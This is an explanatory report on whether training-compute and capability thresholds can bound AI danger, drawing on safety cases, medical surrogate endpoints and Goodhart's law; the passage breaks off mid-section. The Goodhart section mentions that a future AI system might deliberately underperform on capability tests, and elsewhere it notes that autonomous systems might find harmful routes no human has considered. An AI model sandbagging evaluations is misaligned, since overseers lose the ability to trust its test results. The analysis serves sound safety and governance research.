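# Training-compute thresholds and correlated capabilities as bounds on danger from AI

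## What do these thresholds measure, and why not measure danger itself?

In AI safety, a threshold is a level of some measurable property of an AI system above which a rule, test or prohibition applies. This report covers thresholds on two properties. The first is the amount of computation used to train a model. The second is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI agent's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. Neither property is itself a harm. A model trained with an enormous amount of computation might only summarise invoices, and a program can copy itself without damaging anything. People set thresholds on these properties because they are easier to measure than danger itself.

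### Why danger is hard to measure directly

The underlying concern is risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Some industries estimate risk well enough to write it into their rules. The paper gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits are usable because aircraft and reactors have long operating records and engineers know a good deal about how they fail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts aviation with advanced AI systems, which have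 no such record and are new, opaque and still changing quickly.

How much the missing record matters depends on the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as a product,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a successful attempt does. The part due to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, added up over all the kinds of attack. For cyberattacks there is evidence on each term, from breach reports, catalogues of software flaws and trials on simulated networks. The estimates are still very rough. The baseline that Anterola and colleagues adopt for cybercrime damage worldwide is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval running from $100 billion to $1 trillion,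 while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

Danger is even harder to estimate for sophisticated biological attacks. The base rate of successful attacks in the modern era is effectively zero, so N is close to zero, nobody has observed P, and h is a hypothetical casualty count. Experts can estimate these values, and careful questioning can refine their estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold for biological risk. The lack of successful attacks is also little reassurance, because would-be attackers did not have the AI system in question.

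The evidence that does exist is also split between companies and governments, and estimating risk requires information from both. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on weak points in society.

Experiments might make up for the missing history, but the most informative ones on weapons are largely ruled out. These would be "uplift studies", which compare how well people carry out a task with and without an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an uplift study on real weapons could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results might help someone who wants to do harm. Researchers therefore often test harmless procedures that call on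 similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, and infer from the results how much an AI system would help with a real weapon.

Harm can only be estimated until it happens, and some precautions have to be taken before there is even a model to test. A developer who fears that someone will steal a model has to secure the computers before training begins, and a regulator who wants to set conditions on how a company trains a model has to impose them by then too. Bengio and colleagues call a broader version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

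### Proxies, misses and false alarms

So people set the threshold on a proxy, which is a quantity they measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. The manager of a swimming pool, for example, can't directly measure the danger of drowning, but can measure the depth of the water with a marked pole, and depth is a tolerable proxy for that danger.

Suppose the manager is thinking of an accident in which an adult who cannot swim steps off the edge, finds no floor underfoot and goes under before anyone can help. This is a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, the steps by which it happens, and the abilities or conditions those steps need. One step here needs water too deep to stand in, so the accident is unlikely in a pool one metre deep. One metre can therefore serve as a partial bound, meaning a threshold below which some kinds of danger are unlikely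 while others remain possible. A toddler can still drown in a metre of water, and an adult who dives in head first is in more danger in a shallow pool than in a deep one.

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous AI system that falls below the threshold, like the shallow pool in which a diver breaks his neck. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless system that falls above it, like a four-metre pool that only a trained water-polo team enters.

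Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the limits in current proposals for metering access to computation would leave enough computing power for several kinds of harmful campaign. It also profiles ordinary commercial and academic work with AI and finds that limits low enough to block these campaigns would disrupt much of that work.

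### Training compute and FLOP

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Training exposes the model to data and gradually adjusts its parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values.

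FLOP is a total count of operations. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed, but the two differ as distance differs from speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates this with the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second at its peak, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force. That total is about 53,000 chip-weeks, so 10,000 A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach it, and longer in practice because chips do not run at peak speed throughout.

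Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price for a newer chip that they admit is optimistic. Their estimates exclude staff and everything before and after the main training run. They also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

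Training compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's planned structure and the amount of data, and has a strong commercial incentive to estimate it accurately. The company that rents out the computers can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or the data. And for a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a less capable model, whereas a developer can game a test score without making the model less capable.

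The definition leaves open which stages of training to count. Developers first put a model through one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it in further stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that the later stages usually added around 1 percent to the total and that re-counting after every refinement would be impractical. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead counts all the computation meant to improve the model before release, including computation used to produce artificial training data. The choice made little difference to most totals in 2024, but it matters more if, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

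### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish compute thresholds, capability thresholds and risk thresholds. The main trade-off in their comparison is that the quantities we can know earlier and more reliably are less closely related to harm.

| Threshold | Quantity | When it can be known | Bearing on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Estimate before training, final count before release | Remote: a rough guide to ability, and so to harm |
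| Capability | What the model can do in tests | During training and afterwards | Closer, but silent on who will use the ability and against what defences |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Whenever someone makes an estimate, though for rare harms there is little to check it against | Direct, if the estimate is sound |

Training compute is an indirect measure of danger because the two are linked through a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a score for how far its predictions fall from the data. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at useful tasks, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk.

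A capability threshold skips the early links and applies directly to what a model can do. Under one such threshold, a company must add safeguards once its model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A threshold on ARA is also a capability threshold. What a model can do may still differ widely from what happens in the world. The same knowledge of chemistry is useful to a pharmaceutical laboratory and a poisoner, and the outcome also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well prepared their targets are.

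A risk threshold is defined by the harm itself. For example, it might prohibit releasing a system that raises the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds can also put very different dangers on one scale, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not guard heavily against one danger while neglecting a larger one. But danger is hard to measure, and a company that may proceed only if its estimate is low has a reason to produce a low estimate.

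Real documents mix these kinds of threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 and found that OpenAI's referred to what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Koessler and colleagues propose combining the kinds of threshold. A company, or preferably a regulator, would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use threat models to work out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and set the capability thresholds there. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on capability tests, with the risk estimate as their justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had shown that their thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining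 risk below a stated tolerance. The best score was 50 percent, and half of the developers got 10 percent or less. The capability thresholds in use today are therefore more directly related to harm than compute thresholds are, but developers set their exact levels largely by judgment.

### The question in dispute

People usually defend training compute as a good first filter, and rarely as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which a thorough assessment follows only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that compute has limited power to predict risk but may work as a cheap initial screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers accept compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and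 others would use them only alongside closer proxies.

Even using a compute threshold only as a filter assumes that it partially bounds danger. A closer look at models above the threshold can expose false alarms, but the rule itself doesn't require that look for models below it, so the filter works only if those models pose little danger.

Some would rely on compute much more heavily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls compute an indirect proxy but still proposes using it to set the point at which development must pause, partly because capability tests cannot cover every danger that an advanced system might pose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and too quick to change for fixed thresholds to do much good. Both sides agree that the measure is indirect,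 but they disagree about whether a quantity that only correlates with danger can be used to limit it.

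## When does falling below a threshold show that a system is not dangerous?

A system that lacks a measurable property cannot cause a harm that requires that property. If the property only tends to accompany the harm, a system without it is less likely to cause the harm but still might.

### Necessary conditions

If every route to a harm requires a certain ability, a system without that ability cannot cause the harm. In the product N × P × h, the probability P that an attempt succeeds because of the system is then zero, so the expected harm is zero whatever N and h are. Not having to estimate N and h is a considerable advantage for harms such as biological attacks, where nobody can estimate them well.

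Crossing the threshold removes one reason to think a system is safe, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. Swimming the English Channel requires being able to swim, but most people who can swim could not do it. Likewise, a system with the ability in question may lack another ability that the harm requires, nobody may try to misuse it, or the target's defences may hold.

Often only some of the ways to cause a harm require the ability being measured. A system that cannot write working software cannot help a criminal break into a hospital's network with a new malicious program, but it might still help him talk a receptionist into giving up a password. A threshold on the ability to write software is therefore only a partial bound on the danger of a break-in.

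Abilities also come in degrees, so someone has to decide how low to set the threshold. Suppose that a certain cyberattack requires a system that can solve problems which take a skilled person ten hours. Any threshold of ten hours or less is then safe, but a threshold of twelve hours is not, because a system that can solve eleven-hour problems could carry out the attack without crossing it. In practice nobody knows the true figure. Someone who fears that it might be as low as two hours will set the threshold at one, and every system whose ability lies between one and ten hours will then trigger a false alarm.

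### How many dangerous systems a correlated proxy misses

If the proxy only correlates with danger, a low threshold makes misses rarer but can't rule them out. Suppose that 10,000 AI systems each have a proxy score and a danger score, and that nobody can observe the danger score directly. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a single number, the correlation, describes how closely they move together. At a correlation of 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and at a correlation of 1, either score determines the other exactly. In this example, the top 1 percent on danger (100 systems) count as dangerous, and the top 5 percent on the proxy (500 systems) lie above the threshold.

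Dangerous systems score more than 2.33 standard deviations above average on danger, and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above average on the proxy. If a system's danger score in these units is d and the correlation is ρ, its proxy score follows a bell curve with mean ρd and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.8, a system that only just counts as dangerous has an expected proxy score of 0.8 × 2.33 = 1.86, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it falls below the threshold about 36 percent of the time. More dangerous systems fall below it less often, and the miss rate across all dangerous systems is about 23 percent. At a correlation of 0.95, the miss rate is about 1 percent.

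| Correlation (illustrative) | Share of systems above the threshold | Misses, out of 100 dangerous systems | False alarms, out of 9,900 harmless systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 64 | 464 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 23 | 423 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1 | 401 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 9 | 909 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2 | 1,902 |

With a correlation of 0.8, which would count as strong in most of social science, the threshold misses almost a quarter of the dangerous systems. Falling below it is still some reassurance, since a system there has about a 1 in 400 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 for all systems. With a correlation of 0.95, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Whether 1 in 400 is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be. Of the 500 systems above the threshold, 77 are dangerous and the rest are harmless. Even a perfect proxy would produce 400 false alarms at this threshold, because only 100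 systems are dangerous.

These figures rest on convenient assumptions. Nobody has a danger score from which to calculate a correlation, and real danger may not follow a bell curve. The systems that matter are the few strongest, and a correlation across thousands of mostly weak systems may be a poor guide to them.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A developer who wants more than a correlation can try to show that the tested ability is necessary. Developers usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how to adapt safety cases to AI, dates their formal beginning to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

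Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of safety argument, using the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), he may be in jail (control), he may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may say that the diamond is safe (deference). Only the inability argument holds regardless of what the robber wants and how well the diamond is guarded. For an AI system, the inability argument is that tests show it lacks an ability needed to cause a given harm, so it could not cause that harm even if its developer removed every restriction.

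An inability argument has roughly this form:

1. The list of routes to the harm is complete.
2. Every route on the list requires the ability that the test measures.
3. The test would have found the ability if the system had it.
4. The test did not find it.
5. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

Clymer and colleagues also require that the system will not acquire the ability later, for example by learning from its users or because someone trains it further. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise.

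Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks. Each of their threat models combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with no technical expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testing this on a real power station would be reckless, so evaluators use "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Separate sets of exercises cover finding flaws and exploiting them. The threshold is the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. To set it, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises with only an internet search to help them. If the AI system does not raise non-experts to that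 level, the developer concludes that this threat model is of no concern.

#### Is the list of routes complete?

Nobody can test a system against every conceivable attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If a system can't help with basic attacks, they reason, it is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. Their reasoning depends on the ability to help with easy attacks being a necessary condition for the ability to help with hard ones. This is true where a hard attack includes an easier one as a step, but it would fail for a system that is unusually good at something advanced and poor at something basic.

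Goemans and colleagues propose that developers handle unforeseen kinds of attack by watching for them after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and withdrawing the system in an emergency. They point out that harm might come faster than anyone could react, and that a company has strong reasons to keep its product on the market. A company also cannot recall a model whose parameters anyone can download. Even a plan that worked would not be evidence that the system is unable to carry out these attacks, so for them the argument no longer rests on inability.

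How complete the list must be depends on who might cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, consider misuse by people easier to assess, since evaluators need only find the routes that human attackers could find. Evaluators may still be unable to do this when the attacker is a well-resourced state. Harm from an AI system acting on its own is harder to assess, because the system might find routes that no human has considered. Clymer and colleagues accept that evaluators will always overlook something, and require only that evaluators be "sufficiently competitive" with their likely opponents. This standard is more realistic, but an argument that relies on it is not a proof, because it assumes that the opponents will overlook whatever the evaluators overlooked.

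#### Does every route require the tested ability?

Clymer and colleagues give the example of a test with questions about developing biological weapons and a pass mark of 50 percent. A chatbot that fails these basic questions probably could not give a terrorist a complete recipe, which depends on the same knowledge. Failure is much weaker evidence that the chatbot could not help someone who already knows the facts fix a failed experiment. Under Barnett and Thiergart's strict version of the requirement, success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. They think evaluators with enough expertise may be able to justify this claim for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify it for systems acting autonomously, which may succeed in inhuman ways that do not use the tested skill.

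Developers make a similar assumption about models that do not exist yet. They look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. Some orderings are fairly safe to assume, such as that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. In general, though, Barnett and Thiergart find no rigorous way to show that a given precursor must come first. The gap in training compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability also has to be wide enough for a test to fall inside it, and nobody can predict its size.

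#### Would the test have found it?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a system that completes a task can do at least that much. Tests therefore give a lower bound on ability, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. To get closer to one, Clymer and colleagues recommend training the system on human demonstrations of the test task and checking whether it still fails. Not every developer justifies the claim that its tests match the effort of a real attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI's framework a zero on this criterion.

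Clymer and colleagues would also leave a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system fails even a much easier version, the developer can have underestimated it somewhat and still be right that it can't do the dangerous task. This amounts to setting a lower threshold, which, as usual, produces more false alarms.

Goemans and colleagues call completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. In their template, they assume some claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a system's ability. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future. For example, if each of the first three premises has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent. If any of them is false, the system might still be harmless, but the argument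 would no longer show that it is.

Because of these gaps, Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. They say that tests without such justification are still useful, but are not grounds for calling a system safe.

A compute threshold needs one more premise than a capability test does, because compute is not itself an ability. The premise is that nobody can produce the dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. This may be true when a legislature sets the threshold but become false within a few years as training methods change.

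### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with measures that track an outcome well until something changes. A clinical trial would ideally test whether a treatment helps patients live longer or feel better, but this can take many years and thousands of patients. Researchers are therefore tempted to use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

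In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for when this is legitimate. A test that finds no effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test that the treatment has no effect on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, writes the condition in terms of rates, which in simplified notation is

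λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a correlation establishes only this second condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement as very high and probably unrealistic.

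The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed what can happen when a surrogate is inadequate. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. Because it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also save lives, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take them before anyone had checked whether they did.

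According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to see whether one would suppress the extra beats. Each patient had survived a heart attack and was having at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. By March 1989 the investigators had tested 2,309 patients, and a drug had worked in 1,727. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. So the investigators compared survival among patients in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate.

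After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7 percent) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0 percent). Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were also 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heart rhythm or have a non-fatal cardiac arrest, the kind of event the treatment was meant to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

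The extra beats had been a good sign of which untreated patients were at risk, but they did not predict what the drugs would do, because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not reflect. Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and they list several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in the harm, or the disease may also do harm by other pathways. They consider it most important that a treatment can have effects of its own, unconnected with the disease.

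Treatments that lower cholesterol can affect deaths from heart disease and deaths from other causes differently. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. Lower cholesterol was thus a misleading surrogate for the earlier treatments as a group, but it correctly indicated a benefit from simvastatin. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming therefore argue in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may not be valid for another.

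A proxy fails when something changes the outcome in a way the proxy does not track. It can be reliable for years and then fail like this, because its record comes from conditions in which nothing affected the outcome that way. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that candidate surrogates usually hold up when researchers compare individual patients but less often when they compare treatments. A correlation between training compute and ability across existing AI models is like the comparison of patients, so it does not tell us what a new training method would do. Algorithmic progress can make compute fail as a proxy because it raises ability without raising compute.

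The heart specialists found the bypass by counting deaths in two groups. AI evaluators can't run that trial for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to look for possible bypasses by reasoning about causes. One failure also doesn't show that a proxy is useless everywhere. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the trial's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover.

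### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also fail because people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Algorithmic progress would weaken a compute threshold even if no law mentioned compute, whereas a Goodhart failure happens only because people respond to the threshold. The two kinds of failure can overlap, as with the heart drugs, which doctors prescribed because they reduced extra beats.

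*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified a year earlier. The simplest, called regressional, needs only an imperfect correlation. A basketball team that chooses players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. The same thing can happen under a threshold without anyone cheating. In the illustrative calculation with a correlation of 0.8, about 5 percent of the systems right at the threshold are dangerous. If a developer builds ten different systems just under the threshold and releases the most capable, and the most capable is also the most dangerous, the chance that the released system is dangerous is nearly 40 percent (1 − 0.954^10 ≈ 0.38). By choosing the most capable system under the threshold, the developer chose the one for which the proxy was most misleading.

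How much such a search can find depends on how large the rare gaps between the measure and the true goal are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of these gaps, meaning how often very large ones occur. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing hard for the measure can harm the goal, not just fail to advance it. For a compute threshold, the worrying case would be an occasional design with far more ability than expected from its training compute.

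In the extremal mechanism, pressure on the proxy leads people into new conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, developers who want the most from a fixed amount of training compute might adopt designs unlike those of any model researchers used to estimate the correlation.

The causal mechanism applies when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system whose longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long. Rewarding length produces long answers that are no better. Training compute is less exposed to this failure than many proxies, because compute does help to produce ability.

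Finally, in the adversarial mechanism, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. A developer could move computation into a stage of development that the rule does not count. For capability tests, Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system is bad at, and that a future system might deliberately underperform.

Developers therefore have a motive and some means to stay just under a regulatory threshold, but this does not show that any of them has done so. One sign would be an unusual number of models with reported training totals slightly below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. However, a company may stop there because its budget ran out, and a developer that shifted computation into uncounted stages might report a total far from the threshold.

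## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

The correlations in the earlier illustration were invented, but researchers have measured several of the links between training compute and danger. With test scores counted as a separate step, the chain runs from compute to loss, then to test scores, dangerous abilities and finally harm. The evidence is good for the first link and weaker for each later one.

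### Compute and loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A scaling law is a formula relating its loss, or prediction error, to the resources that go into training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the usual form, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020:

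log e = a + b log C

Here e is the error, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Since b is negative, the error falls as compute rises. The formula is a power law. The error is proportional to C^b, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^b. If b were −0.05, for example, the factor would be 0.89. The first tenfold increase would remove 11 percent of the error, and the next would remove 11 percent of what remained but require adding ten times as much compute as the first.

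A later version, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, separates the two things that compute pays for. In simplified notation it is

L = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and F the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are positive constants. The two fractions shrink separately, so a developer who keeps adding parameters without adding data eventually gains almost nothing. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different losses, and the simpler law in C holds only if developers balance N and D sensibly.

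The same two quantities give a quick estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper gives the same total, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. This total is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

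Epoch AI also estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying chip-hours by the speed the chips actually reached. The two methods give similar figures for Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23 and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP) but differ more for Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP). When a developer publishes neither kind of information, outsiders can only estimate a wide range. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25, so an outsider could not be sure that GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also makes compute harder to count. Gemini 1.5 Flash was distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it is debatable how much of Pro's compute should count toward Flash's total.

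These are counting problems, and a regulator with access to the developer's records could solve most of them. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, and this is the most reliable step in inferring what a model can do from its compute.

### Loss and test scores

A model's capabilities improve less smoothly than its loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that supports using such thresholds as a filter, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3's development. Early models scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

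Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, that rises to 59 percent, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can produce a jump in an all-or-nothing score. The article's reply is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because a wrong sum is wrong however many of its digits are correct. This applies with some force to danger, since a harm that takes many steps may also need every step to succeed. A regulator who extrapolated from the smooth loss curve could then set the threshold too high.

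Losses on different data are hard to compare, so studies across developers usually compare compute with test scores directly. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing, and above that level scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, but scores are scattered much more widely around the trend. Newer models also tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute.

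Mertens and colleagues have by far the largest sample, 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to its training compute, developer and release period to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explained. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent among the 122 from major developers. In the full sample, 47 percent of the variation came from differences between individual models that none of the three factors explained.

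A factor that accounts for 32 to 45 percent of the variation in an exam score has a correlation of very roughly 0.6 to 0.7 with that score. With a correlation in that range, the threshold in the earlier illustration would miss about half of the dangerous systems, even if the exam score measured danger perfectly.

The sample may make compute look like a weaker predictor than it is. Mertens and colleagues trace 770 models on the public leaderboard they used to 211 base models that other people had modified. They gave each modified version the compute of its base model, so compute could not explain any difference between versions of the same base model. A regulator who counts only pre-training compute would also treat these versions alike, though they may differ a good deal. Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training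 compute. Epoch AI lists Llama 3 70B and its successor Llama 3.1 70B with the same compute, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but they scored 22 and 39 percent on MATH Level 5.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of the time. They calculated this by splitting up the score of a single model at each end of their period, so it is not a share of the variation among frontier models. Compute accounts for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and for 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Between these two models, the score rose from 30 to 85 percent and estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the figure is an outside guess.) An increase that large outweighs the other factors, but compute thresholds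 are seldom used to distinguish between models that far apart in compute.

In the same study's full sample, a smaller, tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 30 to 49 percent. Among the major developers' models, the same increase would raise accuracy from 30 to 56 percent in the half trained with less compute, but only to 41 percent in the half trained with more. Each half contains just 61 models. If the difference is real, compute distinguishes less well among large models than among small ones, and the legal thresholds apply to large models.

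One way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models that a single developer built with the same data and methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this for three generations of Llama, using a scale of general capability that combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope varied between generations. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.28 to 0.46 units, or between a quarter and a little under half of the distance from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). Each generation included only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the slope was so much lower in the third.

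### Models of similar size

A correlation that is strong over a wide range becomes weak over a narrow part of it, even though the underlying relationship has not changed. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, age is an excellent guide to reading ability in a school with pupils from five to eighteen. It is nearly useless within a single class of ten-year-olds, because they are all almost the same age and their reading differs for other reasons.

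If the correlation over the full range is r, and the spread of the proxy within the narrow group is a fraction u of its full spread, the correlation within the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and a quarter of the spread, this comes to 0.32.

The effect is clear in Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond scores, which gives compute estimates for 20 of the models it lists. The correlations below are calculated from that table, using the logarithm of compute.

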